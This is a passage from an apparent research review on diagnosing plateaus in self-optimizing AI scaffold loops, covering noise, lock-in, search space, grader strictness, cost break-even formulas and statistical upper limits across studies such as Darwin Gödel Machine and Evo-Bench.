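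Five rounds is also a small search. Wang and colleagues doubled the budget to ten rounds for Claude Opus 4.6, and the pass@1 score with tests was 73.6 instead of 73.0. On the separate test tasks, the ten-round score was 63.0, compared with 63.3 for the starting scaffold. These results make it somewhat less likely that a small budget explains the plateau, but they don't rule it out, because doubling the number of independent candidates has only an even chance of finding a better one.

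The result may also be flat because many of the fixes written under harness scaling applied to only one task. For a task that involved building a compiler, the model recorded which version of another program to install and which command to run first. The next attempt passed, but the note was no use for other tasks. Wang and colleagues also found a group of hard tasks that no edit helped with. A model ceiling would look like this, but five to ten rounds are too few to establish one.

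### Games in which scaffold changes helped

The same study found clear gains on games. On ARC-AGI-3, full freedom to revise the scaffold raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 21.1 to 38.2 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 43.3 to 77.5. Both arms had at most 2,000 actions per game.

A missing tool can look like a limit of the model. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match symbols on a grid. When it could revise only its written notes, it misread the symbols and spent 1,320 actions trying combinations on the second of six levels without solving it. When it could also write tools, it wrote a program that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, including rotated and mirrored versions. It then solved that level in 32 actions and the whole game in 256.

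The budgets were equal in game actions but perhaps not in computation. Writing and running tools did not count as game actions, and Claude Opus 4.8 ran its own tools about 130 times per game. The scoring also rewards using few actions. The scores therefore show that tools help a model use game actions efficiently, but not that they save tokens or money.

EdgeBench is a stricter comparison because its 12-hour limit included the time spent revising the scaffold. The models wrote programs to play five computer games and used the scores to improve the programs. The table gives the best score so far, averaged over the five games and two runs.

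| Hours | GPT-5.4, fixed scaffold | GPT-5.4, revised scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8, fixed scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8, revised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.0 | 32.8 | 44.4 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 42.0 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 48.8 |
| 6 | 42.7 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 51.9 |
| 12 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 48.3 | 54.7 |

For GPT-5.4, stopping after two hours would have made scaffold revision look harmful, but revision was ahead by the end. In the theme-park game, Claude Opus 4.8 with a fixed scaffold scored 38.4 after two hours and did not improve in the next ten. With a revised scaffold, it scored 35.4 after four hours but finished at 47.8. The plateau therefore reflected the fixed scaffold rather than the model's limit, unless the difference between the arms was luck, as each had two runs. Revision scored higher in seven of the ten combinations of model and game.

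These games gave detailed feedback during play, and a tool written early could help hundreds of times within the same game.

### When a reusable scaffold repays its cost

Comparing a scaffold loop with extra attempts at equal cost can understate the loop's value. A team pays for extra attempts on every new task, but it pays for a scaffold search only once and can use the result on thousands of tasks. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how much the scaffold improves results on new tasks. If the gain is zero, as Wang and colleagues found on average, the search never recovers its cost.

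Other studies found gains that carried over to held-out tasks. Xu's loop started from a 49-line scaffold and drew its tasks from five benchmarks. On held-out tasks, GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0, both statistically significant. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be noise. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2 points because its new scaffold deleted information it needed, including users' requests. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time, so the loop mostly repaired a very basic scaffold.

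In *HarnessCompass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent fixes that help only one task by rejecting any edit that mentioned a particular task. GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 54% to 66% in five rounds, and they report that the scaffold also helped on held-out tasks and with other models. Part of the 12-point gain may be inflation from selection on the search tasks. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* found that two earlier methods did worse than the starting scaffold in 12 of 24 held-out comparisons.

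When a scaffold does improve results, the number of tasks needed to repay the search is the one-time cost divided by the saving per task. *ML-Agent* (2025) uses this formula for a model trained to do machine-learning work. Its training cost $322.81, so a saving of 10 cents per run would repay it after about 3,200 runs. For a scaffold that solves more tasks, the saving is what the same extra successes would have cost through plain sampling:

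N = C/(g × v − x)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of tasks needed to break even |
| C | cost of the search |
| g | held-out gain, as a share of tasks |
| v | cost of solving one more task by sampling |
| x | extra cost of running the new scaffold, per task |

Xu's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol allow a rough calculation. The cheapest search cost $203, and its attempts at training tasks averaged $0.63 each. The starting scaffold used the cache about equally well, so its attempts probably cost about the same, which makes x roughly zero. Suppose tests can identify failures and a second attempt fixes 20% of them. That rate is plausible because about 20% of the starting scaffold's wrong answers became right with the evolved scaffolds, while about as many right answers became wrong. Solving one more task by sampling would then cost $0.63/0.2, or $3.15. A gain of 5 points would be worth 5%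 of that, about $0.16 per task, so the search would repay its cost after about 1,300 tasks.

The most expensive search cost $650 and produced a scaffold with nearly the same held-out score. Its attempts averaged $2.07, which is $1.44 more per task. The 5-point gain is worth only $0.16 per task, so this scaffold would not repay its cost however many tasks it handled.

Without tests, sampling is much less efficient, so a better scaffold is worth more. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, four extra attempts per task raised the score by about 4 points when the model chose the final answer itself. At $0.63 each, those attempts would cost $2.52 per task. If a scaffold made them unnecessary, the cheap search would pay for itself after about 80 tasks and the expensive one after about 600. These figures combine different models and benchmarks, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

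Testing the scaffold adds to the one-time cost. Scoring a scaffold on Xu's held-out tasks took 507 attempts, so scoring the starting and final versions would cost about $640 at $0.63 per attempt. Adding this to the $203 raises the break-even point with tests from 1,300 tasks to about 5,300. El and colleagues calculated the cost per correct answer from their own experiments. Their automatically designed agents became cheaper than the starting library after about 15,000 questions on two of the four question sets, but never on the other two.

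Evolved scaffolds should also be compared with existing ones. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 60.6% with the evolved scaffolds and 59.6% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a difference well within the margin of error. A team that could use Codex would have had about the same success rate without paying for a search.

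## Testing whether the model itself is the limit

A longer search on a sound test may bring no further gain even if the model has not reached its limit. Nobody can observe that limit directly, because an experiment tries only a tiny fraction of the possible scaffolds. The best true performance found so far is only a lower bound on the model ceiling, which may be far higher.

A team can still collect indirect evidence by changing one part of the experiment, keeping the rest fixed, and checking whether the plateau moves.

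### Four changes and how to read them

| Change | If the held-out score rises | If it stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger solver | The test has headroom, but the old solver may have had room to improve too | The test, the scaffold or the search is probably the limit |
| Stronger proposer | The old solver could do better, and weak proposals held it back | Weak evidence of a solver limit, because both proposers may lack the same information |
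| Wider search space | The old search space left out useful changes | These additions did not help, but others might |
| Training the solver's weights | The new weights work better with this scaffold, but a better scaffold might have given the same gain | The training data or method may have been poor |

Switching to a stronger solver is the easiest change to make and the hardest to interpret, because a better model usually scores higher whether or not the old one had reached its ceiling. A flat result can also mislead, because the loop selected its scaffold to suit the old solver. *DarwinX* (2026) recommends re-scoring all stored versions after the weights change, though it did not measure how much of a scaffold's benefit remains with a new model.

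Changing the proposer or widening the search space does not change the solver. If the held-out score then rises, the solver had not reached its limit at the old plateau, unless the new scaffold solves the tasks itself, as the 503-line ALFWorld program did.

Without such a change, a flat curve has several explanations. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrite its own scaffold for text-based games. Scores rose by 39.3 points on BabyAI and 15.0 on MiniHack, but not at all on NLE, which is based on the difficult game NetHack. Zhou attributes the flat NLE score to the model's limits but also mentions that NLE gave too little feedback to guide the search. The experiment also switched off the model's reasoning mode during play, so any ceiling it reached applies to the model without reasoning. Rewarding partial progress in one run and switching reasoning on in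 another would help separate these explanations.

### When every method stops at the same number

Gideoni and colleagues found a plateau that came entirely from the search space. One of their problems was an uncertainty inequality from mathematics. For an even function f, let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. If f and its Fourier transform f̂ are both zero or negative at zero, then:

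A(f) × A(f̂) ≥ C

Nobody knows the largest constant C for which this holds. Any function that meets the conditions gives an upper bound on C, so the goal is to find functions with a small product. The searches used functions of this form:

f(x) = Σ αₙ H₄ₙ(√(2π)x) e^(−πx²)

H₄ₙ is a Hermite polynomial, and the αₙ are numbers to choose. Mathematicians had obtained a bound of 0.3523 using the terms from α₀ to α₃, and AlphaEvolve had lowered it to 0.3521 with the same terms.

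Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling, and a third method that showed the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs before it wrote new ones, each with a $20 budget. All three used Google models and stopped at 0.3521. OpenEvolve, using OpenAI models, stopped at the same value. These matching results alone do not show that current models could do no better.

Gideoni and colleagues then allowed terms up to α₇ and rescaled the polynomials to reduce rounding problems. With the same $20, all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had lowered it with the old formulation.

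The new value is not the true limit either. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists a bound of 0.32831 and an unpublished one of 0.3102. *Positive quasimodular forms and the sign uncertainty principle* (2026) credits AlphaEvolve with a bound of 0.5671 on the square root of the constant, or 0.3216 on the constant itself. AlphaEvolve therefore stopped at 0.3521 with one formulation and went well below that with another.

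Gideoni and colleagues also created a limit on purpose, in a problem about packing 26 circles into a square. The radii in good solutions add up to about 2.64, with individual radii of up to 0.13. When the researchers capped each radius at 0.1, all three methods stopped at a total of 2.514.

Different methods can also stop at the same score when a better one is possible. On a problem about how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, both sampling methods stopped at 438 and ShinkaEvolve at 402. AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a larger budget and more expert guidance, so 438 was a limit of how those methods searched. Agreement is stronger evidence of a search-space limit when the methods and models differ more, but only widening the space can confirm it.

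People chose the new formulation for the uncertainty inequality, and the search programs could not have changed it. Similarly, people choose which files and tools a scaffold loop may edit. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could write tools as well as notes, so a plateau in the notes-only version would have come from the restriction.

### A better proposer for the same solver

Hu and Tang tested the proposer separately by having a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model write the prompts while the 1.5B model from their main experiment still answered the questions. The table shows held-out gains in points, from eight runs per cell with the 1.5B proposer and five with the 14B one.

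| Task | Selection items | 1.5B proposer | 14B proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 13.7 | 26.1 |
| TREC | 64 | 18.5 | 32.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 24.2 | 32.8 |
| Banking77 | 16 | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| Banking77 | 256 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 1.5 | −3.3 |
| GSM8K | 64 | −1.1 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

On TREC, the small model's own loop gained at most 24 points, but the same solver gained 26 to 33 with prompts from the larger model. The earlier plateau was therefore partly due to the prompts the small model proposed. The 14B loops may also have stopped below the ceiling, since a better proposer might add more.

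The larger proposer helped mainly at the start. Its first rewrites on TREC improved accuracy by 10.0 points on average, compared with 6.8 for the 1.5B model. After the first round, only 9% of its rewrites beat the incumbent, compared with 8% for the small model, and its average rewrite lowered accuracy by 11 points. Comparing only these later rewrites would have shown little difference between the proposers. The larger model also always produced four valid candidates per round, while the small one fell short in 12 to 20% of rounds, which may explain a little of the difference.

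On GSM8K and Banking77, the stronger proposer made little difference. This is consistent with the solver being the limit, but the restrictions on both proposers could also explain it. Each proposer received four mistakes per round and had to write an instruction of under 120 words, and the loops could not add tools, worked examples or a second attempt.

The search procedure can matter as much as the proposer. *Evo²* (2026) compares ways of evolving scaffolds on 60 software-repair tasks, with one model serving as both solver and proposer. With GPT-5-mini, earlier methods reached 19.4 to 24.4% and the new method reached 48.3%, so the earlier methods had stopped at about half of what the model could do. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the new method beat the best earlier one by 2.8 points. The evaluation took the better result of two scaffolds for the new method but tested only one for each of the others,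 which could by itself add two or three points. That could explain the whole lead with Haiku, but not the one with GPT-5-mini.

### Training the solver on its own search results

If changes to the scaffold stop helping, a team can train the solver. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) did this in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, using SOAR on ARC-AGI, a set of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, and the model writes Python programs to carry it out. For each puzzle, SOAR sampled 3,000 programs and made another 3,000 attempts to refine promising ones, then chose the answers by a weighted vote among the programs.

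With an untrained 7B model, search raised the share of test puzzles solved from 1% to 14.25%, but the curve flattened after about 5,200 of the 6,000 attempts. The flattening alone is weak evidence of a limit, because going from 5,200 to 6,000 attempts is only a fifth of a doubling.

Pourcel and colleagues then trained the model on its own search results. Most of its programs were wrong, but a program that fails one puzzle correctly solves a different puzzle whose outputs are whatever the program produces. The researchers relabeled the failed programs this way and used them as training examples.

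The SOAR paper also compared search alone with search plus training at equal compute. A round of SOAR takes 6,000 attempts per puzzle with the untrained model, 6,000 with the trained one, and about 5% extra compute for training. Given 12,600 attempts per puzzle, the untrained model still did far worse than the trained one. Training therefore raised the plateau much more than doubling the search, which had little effect. However, the plotted comparison used the same puzzles that supplied the training data, so some of the advantage may not carry over to new puzzles.

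On the 400 test puzzles, training the 7B model on its own data raised its score from 14.25% to 19.9%. Training it on data from all five models in the study, including four larger ones, raised the score to 33.0%. Two more rounds of training on the test puzzles, without their answers, brought it to 36.25%. Pooling the models' data therefore accounted for more than half of the 22-point gain.

These results show that the weights limited this search procedure, but a better scaffold might have helped the untrained model too. The vote sometimes rejected correct programs, and scores across the models would have averaged 9.5 points higher if one correct program had been enough. The trained models' curves also flattened, and each round of training added less than the one before. Pourcel and colleagues leave open whether the method or something more basic caused this.

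*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested scaffold changes and training separately and together. Two Qwen3.5 models planned trips that had to meet strict requirements, and a stronger model, Kimi K3, revised the scaffold. After these revisions ended, the researchers trained adapters (small sets of extra weights) on the Qwen models' best attempts with the evolved scaffold. The table gives scores out of 100 on 72 held-out tasks.

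| Weights | 4B, starting scaffold | 4B, evolved scaffold | 9B, starting scaffold | 9B, evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.4 | 29.7 | 32.3 | 44.2 |
| Smaller adapter | 29.0 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 43.3 |
| Larger adapter | 25.9 | 35.9 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

Tian and colleagues treat differences below 3.5 points as noise, and raise that threshold to 5 points for comparisons with the untrained 4B model on the evolved scaffold. Training raised the 4B model's score on the evolved scaffold by 6 to 8 points. For the 9B model, the larger adapter alone did about as well as the evolved scaffold alone, and combining them added nothing measurable. A team using only the starting scaffold would have seen training add 13 points to the 9B model's score and might have concluded that the untrained weights could not reach 45, even though the evolved scaffold got them to 44.

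The 4B result doesn't prove that the scaffold had reached its limit either. Kimi K3 received detailed statistics about the scaffold's own checks but no summary of why the scorer had marked plans down. With such a summary, it might have found further improvements.

Splitting the score into two parts shows which scaffold changes still have room to help. An undelivered plan scores zero, so:

score = share of plans delivered × average score of delivered plans

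On the development tasks, the 4B model started by delivering 59% of its plans with an average score of 26.6, which gives an overall score of about 16. It ended by delivering 88% with an average of 33.2, or about 29 overall. Delivering the remaining plans would add only 4 points if they were as good as the others, so any larger gain would have to come from better plans. Both training and scaffold changes can improve plans. The 9B model, for example, already delivered 97% of its plans at the start, and the evolved scaffold raised their average score from 30.9 to 39.2.

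### What repeated failures can rule out

Repeated sampling is a cheaper way to study what a solver can reach. If it solves a task even once in many attempts, and the success wasn't a guess or a scorer error, the solver can produce a solution, and a better prompt might make it do so more often. If every attempt fails, the success rate may still be above zero. As with failed candidates in a flat stretch, setting the chance of k failures in a row to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with them at 95% confidence:

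p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to 2.3%. At a true rate of 1%, it would fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time. That is why the unchanged model in *Phantom Gains* could later solve problems it had failed 128 times.

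Combining tasks gives a tighter upper limit on their average success rate. If all 128 attempts fail on each of 30 tasks, the average is at most about 0.08%, although the rate for a single task could still be much higher.

These limits are specific to one scaffold. For example, without its symbol-matching tool, GPT-5.6 Terra might have kept failing the same game level no matter how often it tried.

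Sampling from many scaffolds explores more widely, but it needs a control with the same number of attempts from one scaffold. *HELIX* (2026) ran 65 scaffolds around the same model, once on each of 100 tasks. Together they solved 79 tasks, while the baseline scaffold alone solved 50. But 65 attempts per task with the baseline scaffold would also have solved more than 50, and the experiment does not show how many. Only two of the other 64 scaffolds beat the baseline, and 23 solved nothing.

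### Do fixed weights guarantee a steady plateau?

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin argue that fixed weights guarantee an eventual ceiling but not steady behavior before it. Suppose a system starts at a score of V₀, can never exceed B, and gains at least ηₜ in round t on average, where ηₜ is never negative. The gains then have to fit into the space that is left:

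η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

A system that starts at 50% with a ceiling of 90% has 40 points left to gain, so at most eight rounds can have an expected gain of 5 points or more. This limit doesn't determine when those rounds happen. The system could gain nothing for a hundred rounds, then write a useful tool and gain 15 points at once.

The argument depends on two premises, which the paper states but does not test. One is that rewriting the scaffold can let a model with fixed weights make changes it could not make before. GPT-5.6 Terra's symbol tool is a good example, as is web access on the search tasks in Evo-Bench. The flat held-out results on Terminal-Bench show that a loop doesn't always find such changes. The premise therefore seems true for some tasks, particularly those where the starting scaffold lacks an important tool.

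The other premise is that, for given weights, some maximum applies to every scaffold the model could build. On a test scored from 0 to 100%, this is true because no score can exceed 100%. The maximum is informative only if it is below the highest score the test can validly award, and the argument gives no way to find that maximum. It may also depend little on the solver if the scaffold can contain programs that do the task on their own. The premise does not apply if the scaffold can retrain the model. A measure such as processing speed may also have no obvious upper limit.

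Even if the scaffold could not make new changes possible, the inequality would not guarantee a smooth curve. The total gain would still be limited, but a search could find a rare, valuable change very late.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured repeated revision with a fixed scaffold. Two Claude models had four rounds to fix each of 55 software issues. From one round to the next, the average gain in the share of tests passed fell from 9.7 to 3.6 to 3.3 points for Haiku 4.5, and from 15.6 to 6.8 to 2.9 for Sonnet. The decline could reflect an approaching ceiling, but the loop also stopped working on each issue once it was solved, which left fewer and harder issues for later rounds. The researchers also found that the amount of code changed per commit declined in a similar way for human programmers before AI tools, so that pattern can occur without a model ceiling.

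They propose an experiment to test the first premise but have not run it. A fixed model would work with four increasingly capable scaffolds: one with no tools, one that lets it run tests, one that also lets it search the code, and one that lets it write tools and keep them for later rounds. Every scaffold would get the same tasks, and every round would run even after a success. The experimenters would record the gain per round and the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If that share stayed the same for all four scaffolds, the added tools would not have extended what the model could do on those tasks. If the share rose with the more capable scaffolds and stayed higher as k grew, that would support the premise. Only the scaffold that lets the model keep its new tools could show a plateau that rises within a run.

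### Reporting an upper limit

Since no experiment can prove that a model has nothing left to give, a report should state how large a missed gain could be. For a large paired comparison on held-out tasks, the one-sided 95% upper limit is:

upper limit = measured gain + 1.645 × standard error

Suppose a change produces a measured gain of 0.5 points and the two versions disagree on 20% of tasks. The upper limit on the true gain is 10.0 points with 60 tasks, 3.8 with 500 and 1.7 with 3,920. All three results could equally be reported as "no improvement", but only the last supports a claim that the change adds less than 2 points. The flat Terminal-Bench result, with 34 held-out tasks and a standard error of about 3.4 points, has an upper limit of about 5.6 points.

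The same calculation works for Hu and Tang's stronger proposer. The table uses their runs with 256 selection items and treats the two sets of runs as independent. Because there are only a few runs, the multiplier is 1.8 to 2.0 instead of 1.645.

| Task | Extra gain with the 14B proposer | 95% lower limit | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 8.6 | 4.3 | 12.9 |
| Banking77 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
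| GSM8K | 0.5 | −2.1 | 3.1 |

Weak proposals clearly held the solver back on TREC, where even the lower limit is well above zero. On GSM8K, the better proposer may have added nothing, but a gain of 3 points is also possible. These limits apply only to the 600 held-out questions.

A team that tries several changes can claim that none adds more than 2 points if the upper limit for each change is below 2. This claim needs no correction for the number of changes. To report the largest gain as an improvement, the team still needs to measure it again on unused tasks.

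The claim should also name the solver, the change and everything that stayed fixed. For GSM8K, it could read: "With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the solver and 20 rounds of four short rewrites, replacing the 1.5B proposer with a 14B one added 0.5 points, with a 95% upper limit of 3.1." The experiment did not test tools, longer prompts or training, which could still add more than that.

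## A complete diagnosis, and two plateaus misread by the agents themselves

The result of one check often changes how to read the next, so it helps to follow one invented case from start to finish. In it, a team runs a self-optimization loop on 60 selection tasks. The loop scores each candidate once and keeps it if it beats the incumbent's stored score. The starting version solves 30 tasks (50%). The best score reaches 38 tasks (63%) at candidate 20 and stays there until the search ends at candidate 40.

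The curve alone is consistent with almost any explanation. If forty candidates were equally good and had independent errors, the best score among them would average 64%, and in at least half of such searches the last 20 candidates would bring no improvement. A real gain of 10 points could also easily go unnoticed on 60 tasks.

### From the raw curve to a verdict

The search took about 2,400 task attempts. The team also has 500 tasks that the loop never used, and decides in advance to treat any gain below 3 points as flat.

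| Check | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen control | 600 | Noise alone would reach 58% |
| Held-out audit | 1,600 | 49% at the start, 54% now |
| Headroom | 0 | Highest valid score about 95% |
| Three runs with triple the budget | 29,200 | 0.8 points more, upper limit 2.1 |
| Same budget, better selection | 27,600 | 4.5 points more |
| Matched sampling, five attempts per task | 5,000 | 66% with the starting scaffold, 71% with the improved one |
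| Stronger proposer | 27,600 | 0.9 points more, upper limit 2.6 |
| Stronger solver | 500 | 74% |

For the frozen control, the team scores the starting version ten times on the 60 tasks. It solves between 27 and 33 of them, with a standard deviation of 2.2 tasks. The team then simulates many searches, each keeping the best of 40 such evaluations, and the best score averages 58%. Luck could explain about 8 points of the 13-point climb. But only about 1% of the simulated searches reach 63%, so part of the climb is probably real.

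The held-out audit supports this, with the current version beating the starting one by 5.0 points (standard error 2.0) on the 500 unused tasks. When the team scores the current version ten more times on the selection tasks, it averages 33 tasks instead of the stored 38, which supports lock-in as an explanation of the flat stretch.

Sometimes an audit finds little or no gain. Zeng and colleagues re-scored every version from runs of two methods on Terminal-Bench, using the same 18 tasks that had guided selection but eight attempts per task instead of one. The gains recorded during the runs were 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the re-scored gains were between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

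Loops can also reject good candidates. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. The experiment scored all valid candidates on withheld tasks, including those the loops did not adopt. The loops adopted only two candidates, although a substantial fraction met the paper's target for improvement on the withheld tasks. Further tests of the three candidates with the clearest evidence supported a real gain.

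The headroom check takes a person's time but no model calls. In the invented case, the reference solutions pass 57 of the 60 selection tasks and 475 of the 500 held-out tasks, so about 95% is achievable. A trivial submission fails, as it should. The team also reads some failed answers to confirm they are wrong. The test therefore has plenty of room for higher scores.

Reading the answers matters because a strict grader can make a model seem to have more room to improve than it does. In one of Zeng and colleagues' audits, the grader accepted only a bare integer, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 11.5% on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems with the starting prompt and 51.0% with an optimized one. Adding one sentence about the answer format to the starting prompt raised its score to 69.3%. With a grader that accepted equivalent answers, the starting prompt scored 80.3% and the optimized one 82.8%. A curve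 that leveled off at 51% under the strict grader would seem to have 49 points left to gain, although the model was already solving more than 80% of the problems.

Next, the team spends a larger budget on both width, by repeating the search twice from the start, and depth, by extending all three runs to 120 candidates. Between candidates 40 and 120, the runs gain 0.0, 0.9 and 1.5 points on the held-out tasks. The upper limit on the average gain is 2.1 points, which is below the margin, so this loop has reached a genuine plateau at about 55%. Real runs may vary more than these. In Zeng and colleagues' re-scored runs, the standard deviation between runs of the same method had grown to 2–5 points by the final round. With that much variation, three runs would usually be too few.

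The team then does three new runs with the same budget. Each tries only 60 candidates and uses the other half of its attempts to re-score the promising ones and the incumbent. These runs average 59.3% on held-out tasks, compared with 54.8% for the old loop, so the solver had not reached its limit at 55%. The 95% interval for the difference is 2.6 to 6.4 points. Re-scoring corrects incumbent scores that were high by luck and also helps the loop choose between candidates, but the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

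Matched sampling takes little enough compute to run earlier, but it has to wait for the improved scaffold. With five attempts per task and tests to pick the best one, the starting scaffold solves 66% of the held-out tasks and the improved one 71%. That 5-point lead is about half the improved scaffold's lead with single attempts. The solver can produce correct answers to at least 71% of the tasks, so a scaffold that recognized them could score well above 59%.

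A stronger proposer raises the score by less than the 3-point margin, so weak proposals are a less likely explanation for the new level. A stronger solver scores 74% with the same scaffold, which confirms that higher scores are possible on the test but doesn't show that the old solver had reached its limit.

About 8 points of the original climb were luck and 5 were real. Poor selection then lowered the loop's score by 4 or 5 points. The team has no evidence of a model ceiling. It also can't yet call 59% a plateau, because it tripled the budget only for the old loop. The extra candidates helped little while selection was poor, but they might help now that selection is better.

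### The explanations and their tests

The table lists the evidence for and against each explanation.

| Explanation | What the curve looks like | Test | Expected result | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ceiling | Selection and held-out scores flatten together | Change the proposer, tools or search procedure but keep the solver | No gain above the margin | A gain above the margin |
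| Too little search | A short flat stretch, or steady gains per doubling of cost | Triple the budget in several runs | A gain above the margin | An upper limit below the margin |
| Noise and lucky selection | A fast early rise, then a flat stretch, with little held-out gain | Frozen control with the same selection, then a held-out audit | The control rises about as much | Selection and held-out gains agree |
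| Lock-in | A long flat stretch after an unusually high score | Re-score the incumbent and the best rejected candidates | The incumbent drops and a rejected candidate beats it | The incumbent's score holds up |
| Acceptance rule too strict | Almost no accepted changes | Re-score rejected candidates that had beaten the incumbent | At least one is clearly better | None is better |
| Full test | Gains shrink near the highest valid score | Check reference solutions and try a stronger solver | Few valid tasks remain unsolved | The stronger solver scores much higher |
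| Faulty scorer | A sudden jump before the flat stretch, or a low score that never moves | Read the outputs and recalculate the results | Invalid work passes or valid work fails | The recalculated scores match |
| Several causes | Any of these | Fix one cause, then repeat the other tests | The curve rises and flattens at a new level | One fix gains as much as all of them together |

### Two Evo-Bench runs

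On Evo-Bench, the proposer has to decide whether its curve has flattened. Huang and colleagues gave each proposer up to 20 iterations, each with one evaluation on the 160 selection tasks. The proposer chose which version to submit for the held-out test. The table shows three runs that they analyzed in detail, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the solver.

| Proposer | Iterations used | Best selection score | Submitted version's selection score | Held-out score |
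|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18 | 49.7 (iteration 10) | 45.4 (iteration 18) | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 | 46.5 (iteration 3) | 42.6 (iteration 15) | 39.1 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 20 | 45.9 (iteration 13) | 45.9 (iteration 13) | 38.7 |

**Qwen3.6-27B** raised the score from 33.0 to 49.7 by adding search, file tools and checks on the solver's answers. It then changed several parts of the scaffold at once. At iteration 15, a faulty answer check crashed 159 of the 160 tasks and the score fell to 0.3. Repairs raised it only to 45.4. Qwen attributed most of the 4.3-point gap between the 49.7 and 45.4 versions to noise, did not re-test either one, and submitted the later version with two iterations unused.

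Qwen had the data for a better estimate. The code was identical at iterations 8, 10 and 12, yet its scores differed by up to 2.2 points. Since the highest of the three was 49.7, their average must be between 48.2 and 49.0. About a point of the 4.3-point gap therefore came from using the highest score instead of the average. The remaining gap of about 3 points is roughly twice its standard error, if repeated scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues treat the fall as real, and it probably was, although a single evaluation of the later version doesn't prove it. Either way, the earlier version was the better choice, and restoring it would have had no downside.

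A best-so-far curve would hide this mistake. It would stay flat at 49.7 from iteration 10 onwards, although the submitted version had scored 45.4.

**DeepSeek-V4-Pro** reached its best score at iteration 3, after adding tools for web search, files and Python. It then mostly adjusted prompts, filters and rules for when to finish. It looked at the solver's raw logs only four times in the whole run. Its scores from iterations 4 to 10 ranged from 35.9 to 43.0. It called iteration 3 an outlier without retesting it, and stopped with five iterations unused.

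Iteration 3 may have been partly lucky, since it was the best of 15 scores, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole 5-point gap between it and the average of DeepSeek's last two evaluations. Those two evaluations used unchanged code and scored 40.4 and 42.6, which made them an accidental frozen control. With noise of that size, the best of 15 equally good versions would typically score about 2.7 points above their average. Re-testing iteration 3 would have taken one evaluation, and DeepSeek used two on unchanged code.

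Neither flat stretch shows the solver's limit. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the proposer, the same solver scored 46.3 on the held-out tasks, about 7 points more than in these runs. The difference is more than three standard errors, although each proposer had only one run.

Kimi-K2.7-Code kept better records. It tested seven more ideas after iteration 13, found no improvement and restored its best version. Its held-out score was no higher than Qwen's or DeepSeek's, and the differences among the three are well within the noise. Restoring the best version prevents losses but doesn't help a proposer find new improvements. Huang and colleagues did not report held-out scores for Qwen's iteration 10 or DeepSeek's iteration 3, so how much the two mistakes affected held-out performance is unknown.

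### Reading a published curve

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own code for 80 iterations, producing one new version each time. An archive kept every version that could still edit code, and later versions could build on any of them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet both solving the tasks and proposing the changes, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%.

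New versions first attempted 10 tasks, then 60 if they passed, and only the strongest went on to 200. With 200 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points. A 30-point gain is far too large to be noise or lucky selection, so the agent did improve on these tasks. But the same tasks guided the search, so the gain on new tasks is uncertain.

In a second experiment, on the programming benchmark Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 selection tasks, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was about a third smaller, at 16.5 points instead of 24. The full benchmark's 225 tasks include those 50, so the gain on the other 175 was probably smaller still, closer to 14 points.

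*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for self-improvement claims, describes a larger gap. One agent rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain different kinds of tasks, so lucky selection may explain only part of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot search three times and got an average score of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These figures match scores of 38, 42 and 42% on the 50 selection tasks. The repeats show that the search reliably reaches about 40% on these tasks, but not that the whole gain is real, because each run would choose its winner by its score on those same tasks and overstate the gain in a similar way.

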